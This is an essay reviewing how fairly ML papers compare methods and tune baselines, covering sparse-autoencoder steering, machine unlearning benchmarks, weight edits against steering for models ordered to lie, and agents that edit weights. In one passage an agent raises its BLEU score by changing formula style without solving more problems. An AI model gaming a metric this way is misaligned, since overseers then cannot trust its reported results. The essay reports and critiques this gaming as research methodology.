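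The experiment also needs a control for the size of the search, because a few of the 131,000 directions may fit a tag by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Applying the same selection to one of these partly random SAEs would show how much the trained features matter.

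The rule for selecting SAE features should count as part of the tuning budget, since nobody has found the best one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, is not the best choice for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by how they change the model's confidence in its next token raised steering scores on all three models tested. If researchers try five selection rules for the SAE, they should also try five versions of DiffMean or LoRA.

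The SAE side of this experiment takes modest compute. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen's whole procedure ran within 24 hours on a single H100 node. Most of the extra compute would go to training a LoRA for each concept, which would provide the comparison most needed to support their claim of near parity.

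## Unlearning: shared code and well-tuned rivals

The dispute over steering left open how sparse autoencoders compare with LoRA, because nobody had trained the rival method on the same concepts. Unlearning researchers have tried to avoid this problem either by tuning the older methods as thoroughly as possible or by running every method in the same code.

### What counts as forgetting

The goal of unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. For example, people may ask a company to delete their photographs after it has trained a model on them. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone solves the problem exactly, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every request. Most unlearning methods instead train the existing model a little further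 to approximate the retrained one.

It is hard to tell how similar an unlearned model is to one retrained without the forgotten examples. Unlearning has gone too far if the model gets every forgotten example wrong, because a retrained model would still get many of them right by generalising from other data. The unusual errors could even reveal the removed examples. Training is also random, so retraining can produce a range of models rather than a single one to match.

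Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, therefore compare two distributions. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, no test can tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers fix δ at a small value and prefer the method with the smaller ε.

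### The first NeurIPS competition

This definition was the basis for a competition that Triantafillou and colleagues ran on the website Kaggle in late 2023, as part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The model was a small image classifier that predicted people's age group from photos of their faces. Teams had to make it forget all the photos of certain people, about 2% of the training set. The 1,121 teams, which could not see the data or the models, made 1,923 submissions.

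The organisers ran each submission 512 times and also trained 512 models without the forget set. For each forgotten photo, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct age group. They then looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. If FPR and FNR are the rates of the two possible errors, the estimate for that photo is

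ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }

Suppose δ is negligible and the best cut-off misclassifies 10% of one kind of model and 20% of the other. Then ε is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the best cut-off did no better than a coin flip, ε would be 0. A photo's points halve with every 0.5 rise in ε, so a photo with an ε of 2.1 earns a sixteenth as many points as one with an ε of 0. The organisers averaged the points over all forgotten photos, then multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one for the retain set and one for new photos.

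Afterwards, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with five published methods, leaving out the fifth-place entry because they could not reproduce it. Several entries outperformed the published methods, both on forgetting alone and on the final score. The entry called Sebastian had the best forgetting score. It resets 99% of the weights in the main layers before retraining them, and its score fell the most when adjusted for accuracy.

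### Choosing a rival's settings by the final score

The published methods needed new settings for this task. Triantafillou and colleagues tuned them "optimistically", meaning they chose the settings using the final score. They tried 27 settings for four of the five methods (three values for each of three hyperparameters) and 15 for the fifth. They scored each setting ten times and kept the one with the best average.

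Choosing settings by the reported score is normally a fault and could have inflated the new method's results in Erase at the Core, but here it could only inflate those of the older methods. Suppose a new method scores 0.60 and an older one scores 0.40, 0.55 or 0.50, depending on the setting. Choosing by the final score gives the older method 0.55, so the new one leads by 0.05. Any other way of choosing among the three settings would give a lead at least as large. If the new method still wins, poor selection among the older method's settings can't be the reason.

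This protection covers only the settings in the grid. For NegGrad+, one of the published methods, the best setting for balancing forgetting against retaining was the highest of the three values tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

It also did not make the two sides equal. The teams had eleven weeks to improve their methods against a public leaderboard that used the same score, and the researchers analysed only the best of more than a thousand teams. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this "strong advantage". They used a new split of the data for the final ranking and another for the paper. This guards against lucky results on particular photos, but it does not help a rival method designed for a different measure of forgetting.

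Optimistic tuning also takes a lot of compute. With 27 settings, ten repeats and 512 models, each older method needed 138,240 unlearning runs. If a run takes a twentieth as much compute as retraining, that equals about 6,900 retrainings. For language models, even the final evaluation can be too expensive to repeat. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one pass cost about $180 in judge-model fees, so the researchers tuned each method on a cheaper stand-in score.

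The procedure is also unrealistic, because it requires retrained models, and anyone who has a retrained model doesn't need unlearning. The resulting score shows what a method can achieve with ideal settings, and users may get worse results.

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore added a test on handwritten characters, with a dataset of the same size. They ran each method with its old settings and then with light tuning, this time giving the new entries and the published methods a similar number of attempts. Only some of the new entries still beat the published methods. Random Label, a published method that first trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, overtook several of them after light tuning. No setting in the grid worked well for Fanchuan, one of the leading entries. Sebastian did by far the best without any new tuning. The competition is therefore good evidence of progress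 on its own task, but much weaker evidence that the winners are better in general.

A baseline's strength also depends on the purpose of unlearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set, the organisers' starting baseline, had the lowest forgetting score of the methods Triantafillou and colleagues compared. But *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reports that the same method is a strong baseline for correcting a model trained on mislabelled images.

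### Nine methods in one code base

For language models, the more common problem was that researchers had tested each method with different code. For example, the code for two benchmarks used different formulas for NPO, a popular method that trains a model away from the answers it should forget. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought nine methods, three benchmarks and 16 measures into one framework. Its conference slides already list 13 methods, some contributed by outsiders.

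Each benchmark covers a different kind of forgetting. MUSE uses news articles and books, and WMDP uses hazardous knowledge. TOFU, which Dorna and colleagues used for their own experiments, has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark's training data. Researchers can therefore produce an ideal unlearned model with little compute, by fine-tuning a fresh copy only on the questions about authors it isn't meant to forget.

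### Testing the measures before the methods

Dorna and colleagues used this property to test the measures themselves. They trained 30 models with the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them. To make the test harder, they varied the form of the training text, which included paraphrases, biographies and, for the second group, wrong answers to the same questions. A good measure of remaining knowledge should score the first group higher. The researchers report the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second, so guessing would give 0.5.

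They then used about 400 unlearned models to check whether each measure's results were stable. They scored a measure lower if the supposedly lost knowledge reappeared after they stored the weights at lower precision, or if an unlearned model relearned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them.

| Measure | Separates the two groups | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
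| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| MinK++ (a membership test) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Extraction Strength depends on how much of the right answer the prompt must include before the model completes the rest. Truth Ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one. A membership test uses a model's confidence on a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data.

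Exact Memorization is essentially the same word-by-word rule, with teacher forcing, that exaggerated the success of model editing. It does well here because the aim is to detect any trace of leftover knowledge, so it makes sense to help the model, whereas a test of an edit should show what the model would write unaided.

The test covers only one benchmark and one model, which has a billion parameters, and Dorna and colleagues say that it needs extending to other models and benchmarks. But it is sensible to test the measures before using them to rank methods, because a ranking by word overlap would have used a measure that gets about one pair in five wrong. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a similar framework, including a test of the measures, for models that also process images.

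### First or sixth with the same models

Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of their forgetting, privacy and utility scores. The forgetting score uses the four best measures of knowledge, the privacy score uses four membership tests to compare the model with a retrained one, and the utility score covers other questions and fluent writing. The last column leaves out the privacy score.

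| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
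| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Removing privacy from the ranking criteria moves SimNPO from first to sixth and GradDiff from last to first. Both rankings use the same trained models, so neither tuning nor code can explain the change. GradDiff directly raises the model's error on the forget set, and it raised the error so much that its models no longer resembled retrained ones.

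The ranking therefore confirms some of the original claims only under certain conditions. SimNPO's developers proposed it as an improvement on NPO, and it scores far ahead of NPO when the ranking includes privacy but well behind when it doesn't. RMU came second on the main ranking, although its developers introduced it for WMDP. There is no sign that the researchers favoured their own work. Mekala and Dorna helped develop AltPO, which does poorly on the main ranking.

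The method of tuning also affects the result. Dorna and colleagues report 27 trials per method, although the grids they list contain only 20 settings for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. They chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which a real user would not have. This is the opposite of optimistic tuning and more realistic, but the main ranking then judges the methods partly on privacy, which they were not tuned for.

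The tuning rule also pushes methods past the target, which is the retrained model. That model scores 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, for a harmonic mean of 0.47. (The paper's table lists 0.58, which includes privacy.) Six of the eight methods score higher than 0.47, so the tuning rewarded forgetting too much. NPO, AltPO and IdkDPO may each have had a gentler setting that would have scored better on all three measures together. SimNPO ranked first under this tuning rule, but optimistic tuning of all eight methods might produce a different order.

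The main ranking also warrants caution because it depends mostly on privacy, which was measured with four membership tests that were the least stable of the 12 measures tested. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that rankings depend on scoring choices. They released the checkpoints, among more than 450 in total, so that others can score the same models differently.

### When many papers share one implementation

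A shared framework removes many accidental differences between experiments, such as those in data, prompt format and scoring code. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because more people read the code. But an unnoticed mistake affects every paper that uses the framework, as happened with ROME in EasyEdit.

TOFU's scoring code shows both effects. In an April 2024 issue on locuslab's GitHub page, a user pointed out that the code computed Truth Ratio and Probability differently from the paper. Another user could not reproduce one of the paper's charts, and a maintainer replied that the team had fixed a bug and would revise the paper. OpenUnlearning has since changed the Truth Ratio formula again to make it measure knowledge, so Truth Ratio scores may mean different things in different papers.

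Some bugs produce no visible error. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) deliberately introduces bugs into the step that teaches a model the facts it will later have to forget. With correct code, the model's accuracy on those facts rose by 0.31 more than its accuracy on other questions. When the code computed the loss over the whole text instead of only the answer, this gain disappeared, but the run still finished normally. Any unlearning method would then have seemed to work, because the model had nothing to forget. Two other suspected bugs turned out to be harmless. Researchers can catch this problem by checking that the model knows the facts before they try to remove them.

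Default settings are probably a more common problem than bugs. OpenUnlearning's defaults are meant for reproducing runs, and its maintainers list tuned results separately, but researchers still use the defaults for comparisons. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) ran four older methods with the defaults. *BLADE* (2026) kept the defaults for most rivals but adjusted two of its own method's nine settings for each benchmark. The eleven methods in *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) mostly share one set of training values. The methods compared in these papers share code but still differ in how well they are tuned.

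How much this matters is clearest in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), on models that process images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU wins clearly and KL Min, another method, seems to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min wins by a wide margin. The researchers think text-only models are less sensitive, but *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that the best settings for language models do not carry over between datasets or models either. (Its purpose is to introduce a method that needs less tuning, so its developers had a reason to stress the problem.)

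None of these papers overturns OpenUnlearning's ranking, but they make it risky to quote the ranking without the tuning rule and the formula behind it. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) ran every method at many settings rather than choosing one, extending the range until it covered both extremes. It reported each method's Pareto frontier, which is the set of results that no other setting of the same method beats on every measure at once. Readers can then see whether one method is better throughout or only at a certain balance between forgetting and utility. On TOFU, a chart of these frontiers should also mark the retrained model's position, since otherwise GradDiff would again get credit for forgetting too much.

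## Weight edits against steering, prompting and training

The unlearning methods in the OpenUnlearning ranking all train the model further, so researchers can give them the same data and search the same kinds of settings. A weight edit, a prompt, a steering vector and a training run have much less in common, because they require different materials and control over different parts of the system.

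| Kind of method | What it takes to build | What its user must control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A written instruction | The system prompt, at every use |
| Steering | Contrasting prompts and a look at the model's internal activity | The software that runs the model, at every use |
| Weight edit | A list of facts or a set of contrasting prompts | The weights, once |
| Training | Example answers and gradient computations | The weights, once |

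A prompt takes almost no effort to add, but anyone who can rewrite the system prompt can delete it. A weight edit stays in place when the system prompt changes, but making one requires access to the weights, which customers who use the model only through an API don't have. Ranking weight edits, steering, prompting and training by score alone ignores these differences, and the score also depends on how much damage to the model the researcher accepts.

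### The usefulness limit

Stronger steering or a stronger edit usually makes a model safer and less useful. Suppose a researcher tests two strengths of each.

| Method | Harmful requests declined | Accuracy lost on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, weak | 70% | 1 point |
| Steering, strong | 78% | 4 points |
| Edit, weak | 60% | 1 point |
| Edit, strong | 90% | 5 points |

If the researcher allows a loss of 2 points, steering beats the edit, 70% to 60%. If the limit is 5 points, the edit beats steering, 90% to 78%. Both results are correct, but a researcher who tests only one limit won't see that the ranking changes.

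In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results in which the better method depends on how much perplexity is allowed to rise. They measured how often Qwen2.5-32B truthfully answered the general-knowledge questions in a set called AI Liar when a prompt ordered it to lie, and used the rise in perplexity to measure side effects. At a rise of about 8%, steering scored 58.0% and their weight edit 46.6%. At their chosen limit of 15%, the edit scored 83.0% and steering was still at 58.0%. Steering's strongest settings reached 97%, higher than any result they report for the edit on these questions, but raised perplexity by 62%.

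### Preference training on toxicity

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal et al., 2024) was an early comparison between different kinds of method. It compared a weight edit called ProFS with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of training, on toxic language. DPO uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to favour the preferred text more strongly than it did at the start.

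ProFS also uses pairs of texts, one toxic and one non-toxic. It runs them through the model, finds the few directions in which the internal activity differs, and projects those directions out of the weights without training. Uppaal and colleagues reported that ProFS needed fewer pairs than DPO and was more robust to mislabelled ones. They also argued that the edit resembles a single DPO step with the noise removed.

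ProFS and DPO learn from the same kind of data, which makes this comparison cleaner than most, but they have different settings. ProFS needs a number of directions and a choice of layers, while DPO needs a learning rate, a number of steps and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO settings that work well with thousands of preference pairs may work badly with fifty, so a claim that ProFS needs less data is convincing only if the researchers retune DPO for each amount of data.

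### An edit against orders to lie

The edit by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues needs no gradients either. They build it in three steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts about the same 25 questions, one asking for false answers and one for true answers.
2. Run both sets through the model and record how active each input of each weight matrix is.
3. Score every weight, and rescale the 4% with the highest scores in each matrix.

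If f and t are the average activity of a weight's input under the two sets, the score of a weight w is

|w| · (0.27f − 0.73t)

The score is positive only if the input is at least about 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a falsehood. The researchers then multiply each selected weight by 1 + α, so an α of −1 sets it to zero.

They tried six values of α with each of five families of prompts, for a total of 30 configurations. One family, for example, asks for wrong answers as part of a story, and another mixes this with direct orders to lie and requests for an honest mistake. Steering had 15 configurations, from three layers and five strengths, and the honest system prompt had three wordings.

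The researchers chose each method's setting on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. A setting qualified only if perplexity rose by less than 15% and the model stayed about as honest as before when told to be honest. A further condition ruled out models that had only become more likely to answer "true" or "false". The table shows the average share of honest answers when models were told to lie, on two sets of questions and five models.

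| Method | Configurations | LIARS' BENCH | AI Liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | 30 | 84.9% | 79.4% |
| Steering | 15 | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Honest prompt | 3 | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Unedited model | – | 63.0% | 54.5% |

(The scoring may have errors in both directions. The researchers disclose that their keyword grader favoured the edit by about 30 points until they added a language model as judge, and the AI Liar scores still come from keywords. On LIARS' BENCH, a small check with human raters suggests that the judge was too generous to steering and the honest prompt.)

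### Whether 30 against 15 matters

The number of configurations matters little. Trying 30 instead of 15 raises the expected best score by only 0.3 standard deviations, by the same calculation as for the best of twenty settings. Scoring on separate questions removes whatever part of that increase is noise.

The scope of the search matters much more. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues could choose the best prompt family for each model, but they built every steering vector from the outright orders to lie. When they used one family for all the models in a supplementary analysis, the edit's lead fell from 4.3 to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH and from 2.9 to −0.3 on AI Liar, even with the best of the five families. Both 95% intervals included zero.

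They also report an edit built from the same prompts as the steering vectors. Averaged over the five models, it scored 76.3% on LIARS' BENCH, compared with 78.3% for steering. On AI Liar, with a slightly narrower range of strengths, the edit scored 73.4% and steering 74.5%. This edit had only six configurations, which put it at a disadvantage in the search, but there is no sign that editing beats steering when both start from the same prompts. The full edit's lead seems to come mainly from better prompts, which might have improved steering too.

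Another experiment in the same paper supports the edit. The researchers gave both methods the same 200 pairs of prompts in one format, such as multiple choice, and tested them on other formats. In single exchanges, the edit averaged 95.8% honest answers and steering averaged 83.4%. Much of the gap comes from Llama, where the edit scored 97.0% and steering 63.5%, but the edit also led by 4 to 8 points on the other three models. The edit may therefore carry over to new formats better than steering at a single layer. In longer conversations the results were mixed, and on two of the four models the edit did worse than no edit.

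The researchers also widened the range of strengths for both steering and the edit after the first test runs. The edit had already averaged 84.6% on LIARS' BENCH before the change, with a similar lead, so the wider range did not produce the result. It would be a serious fault if it had.

### The row that doesn't fit its average

The main results contain a more worrying inconsistency. The edit's five LIARS' BENCH scores average 87.2%, but the paper's bottom row gives 84.9%. The fourth score is labelled OLMo-2-7B, but the published average is consistent with using the appendix's results for the smaller OLMo-2-1B instead.

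The choice of model affects which method wins. In the main table, the edit leads the honest prompt by 3.4 points on OLMo-2-7B, but in the appendix on model size it trails by 17.2 points on the same model and benchmark (60.3% against 77.5%). On OLMo-2-1B, it trails by 3.4 points over three seeds, with an interval that just includes zero. Readers therefore can't rely on the paper's claim that the edit wins on all five models.

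The prompt also beats the edit on LIARS' BENCH for the larger OLMo models, by 9 points at 13 billion parameters and 13 points at 32 billion. But on AI Liar, the edit beats the prompt on the 32-billion model by 52.7% to 28.6%. Whether prompting is good enough seems to depend on the model and on how the instruction to lie is worded.

### Random edits and lost accuracy

Deleting 4% of a model's weights might make it worse at following any instruction, including an order to lie. To test this, the researchers deleted the same number of randomly chosen weights of roughly the same size. Across five models, the random edit raised the rate of lying by 0.3 points, while an edit built from the story prompts lowered it by 22.2 points. On OLMo-2-32B, random deletion raised honesty on LIARS' BENCH by 10.3 points, while the real edit raised it by 42.4. The choice of weights therefore matters, but this control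 doesn't test whether steering would work as well.

The edit has a cost in general knowledge, which looks much larger on one measure than on the other.

| Change in MMLU accuracy | Weight edit | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 2,000 questions, average | −3.4 | −1.8 |
| Same sample, Llama-3.1-8B | −8.4 | −8.3 |
| Questions the unedited model got right, average | −12.9 | −7.5 |
| Same questions, Llama-3.1-8B | −31.9 | −26.0 |

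The first measure compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The second uses the answers the model writes, and a method gains nothing by correctly answering questions that the unedited model got wrong. The second measure therefore exaggerates the loss of knowledge, but a user reading the model's answers would notice the damage it detects.

None of the original conditions limited the loss in MMLU accuracy. When the researchers capped that loss at 5 points and chose every setting again, the edit's average lead on LIARS' BENCH rose from 6.6 to 9.9 points. On Llama, the lead rose from 0.4 to 14.6 points, then fell to 9.2 with a 2-point cap. The edit still leads on average under a stricter cap, but the size of its lead on a single model can depend almost entirely on the cap chosen.

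Some of the damage also doesn't show up in MMLU scores. On a test of following harmless formatting instructions, the edit lowered the score by 6.2 points, compared with 2.0 for steering and 0.3 for the honest prompt. Llama's compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as playing a character who believes something untrue, fell from 97% to 68% with the edit and to 63% with steering, but was 96% with the honest prompt.

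### Using both methods

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that order a model to give sexist answers. The unedited models did so in 57.9% of cases, the steered models in 50.9%, models with a fairness prompt in 30.2% and the edited models in 24.3%. The search was even less equal here, with 36 configurations for the edit, 15 for steering and one wording for the prompt. Trying a few dozen wordings might close the gap of about 6 points between the prompt and the edit.

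Adding the same prompt to the edited models reduced the share to 11.9%, although nobody had tuned the combination. Developers who control both the weights and the system prompt can combine the two methods, so the ranking matters to those who can use only one.

None of this shows how the edit compares with training. The researchers left out fine-tuning because it needs labelled answers and gradients, which they consider "a different cost class". That is a fair reason to limit the claim, but a developer who can edit weights can usually train them too. A small LoRA run would be an obvious baseline, given that the fine-tuning method LocFT-BF outperformed specialised editors.

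### An agent that edits weights

In two papers from November 2026, an AI agent searches for edits by inspecting a model's weights, writing code to change them and testing the result. Neither paper is about safety, but both compare edits with prompts or other kinds of method, and both raise the question of what the competing methods should be given for the comparison to be fair.

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash three kinds of task on a small mathematical model. One was to raise a score by changing at most 131,072 weights, and another was to remove as many neurons as possible without lowering the score. The agent could score up to 50 candidates per run on a development set. It could also experiment freely on a separate pool of examples and fit edits there by gradient descent, so some of its edits came from small training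 runs.

The first score was BLEU, which measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference. In all three runs, the agent found it could raise BLEU on differential equations by changing how the model writes formulas. On one type of equation, BLEU rose by 24% to 32% on new problems, but the model solved no more of them correctly. Random edits of the same size changed almost nothing. Asking for the reference style in the prompt didn't work either, but the researchers tried only two prompts.

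They write that their comparisons are "not equal in search freedom", and the pruning results show why this matters. For the equations, they ran three standard pruning methods at three sizes each, always removing the same share of neurons from every layer. All nine attempts failed the quality condition, even those that removed only 5% of the neurons. The agent, which could choose the calibration text and how much to cut from each layer, removed between 12.5% and 22%.

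On a second task, recognising emotions in short texts, the researchers gave an ordinary search program the same limit of 50 scores and three ways to divide the cuts among layers. The program removed 15.9% of the neurons. The agent's three runs removed 14%, 21% and 55%, but the 55% run failed on hidden data. With a proper search, the standard method was about as good as the agent. The tasks differ, so the agent might still have led on equations against a proper search, but this result makes its lead there weak evidence that the agent is better.

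The emotion edits have a different problem. The agent raised the average F1 on the test set from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451, and a standard linear classifier written into the weights reached 0.424. But the classifier used the rows of weights the agent had found, so the effort counted for it should include the agent's search, unless a simple program could have found the same rows.

Koltcov and colleagues kept two final test sets away from the agent and checked its logs for forbidden access. This was worthwhile because three of the eight final edits for the equation tasks passed on the development set but failed on the first hidden set. The second hidden set is weaker evidence because the researchers rewrote 150 of its reference answers after scoring it, to match the style of the other sets. The new answers are mathematically identical to the old ones, and they report both versions. But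 the change reduced one pruned model's loss from 0.059 to 0.003, which turned a failure into a pass.

### Keeping the best of several agents

*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra agents to repair two small models that answer questions about images. The models often repeat themselves until they reach the length limit and never give an answer. Each agent, which the paper calls an editor, could request 40 forward passes, each answering up to 512 practice questions.

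Three editors worked on the smaller model and four on the larger one, all starting from the original weights. The researchers scored every final edit on 1,000 questions that no editor had seen. They kept the most accurate edit that clearly reduced the number of cut-off answers without lowering accuracy. They could also combine two edits that changed different weights.

| Method | Search | Smaller model | Larger model |
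|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 48.2 | 65.2 |
| Penalty on repeated words | One published value | 52.7 | 70.3 |
| Budget forcing (ends the reasoning at a limit and asks for an answer) | One fixed limit | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| Directional ablation (removes one direction from the weights) | One editor's forward passes | 52.9 | No edit passed |
| Earlier agent's edit | Up to 50 passes | 55.0 | – |
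| Earlier edit with budget forcing | As above | 55.5 | – |
| Keel | Several editors, best edit kept | 56.1 | 72.3 |

The scores are average accuracies on six benchmarks. Neither the editors nor the selection step used these benchmarks, and the researchers removed practice questions that overlapped with them. Keel's lead is therefore unlikely to come from selecting on the test data.

The search was still unequal. Directional ablation had 40 passes, while four editors had up to 160. The repetition penalty and budget forcing had no search, although trying ten values of the penalty on the 1,000 held-out questions would have been simple.

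Keel's score also includes gains from other methods. On the smaller model, three further editors started from the earlier agent's edit, which already provided 6.9 of the 7.9 points gained. On the larger model, Keel uses budget forcing, which gains 6.2 points on its own, compared with 7.1 for the combination. The new edits therefore add about one point in each case. Keel's lead over every baseline on the larger model is statistically significant, but the table doesn't include budget forcing combined with the repetition penalty, the natural baseline for a combined method.

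### What an equal budget means for an agent

The number of trials is a reasonable measure of effort in a search over a grid of settings. But an agent can test an idea in many ways that this count leaves out, so researchers could equalise at least four different things.

- **Trials** are the candidates that receive a score. When Koltcov and colleagues' agent edited weights to raise BLEU, it used only two or three of its 50, but it had already tested ideas on the pool.
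- **Computation** covers everything that runs on the target model. Even without an agent, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues generated about 22,000 validation answers per model to tune their edit and 11,000 for steering.
- **Tokens** are what the agent itself reads and writes. An ordinary search program uses none, while one of Fan and colleagues' editors could work for up to 260 turns or 14 hours at the highest reasoning setting.
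- **Test queries** are the times a method learns its score on the data used for selection. Limiting them reduces overfitting, but says little about cost.

Koltcov and colleagues state that they equalised only the upper limit on queries. On the emotion task, their pruning program used 33 of the 50 queries allowed, while the agent used between 7 and 11. By query count, the agent searched more efficiently, but this measure excludes its tokens and its work on the pool.

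If a paper claims that agents are worth using, the fairest comparison probably gives the agent and an ordinary search the same total budget. If an agent's session costs $50 in tokens and $10 in computing time, the ordinary search should get $60 of computing time, six times as much as the agent used. If the claim is instead that an agent chooses its experiments more cleverly, both sides should get the same number of forward passes, including those on practice data.

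Either way, the budget has to include failed sessions. Fan and colleagues note that the same task can end with a good edit or with none. If half of all sessions succeed, a group that runs three and keeps the best will have a usable edit 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a group that runs one. Koltcov and colleagues report all three runs of each task, so readers can see that the share of neurons removed in the emotion task varied fourfold.
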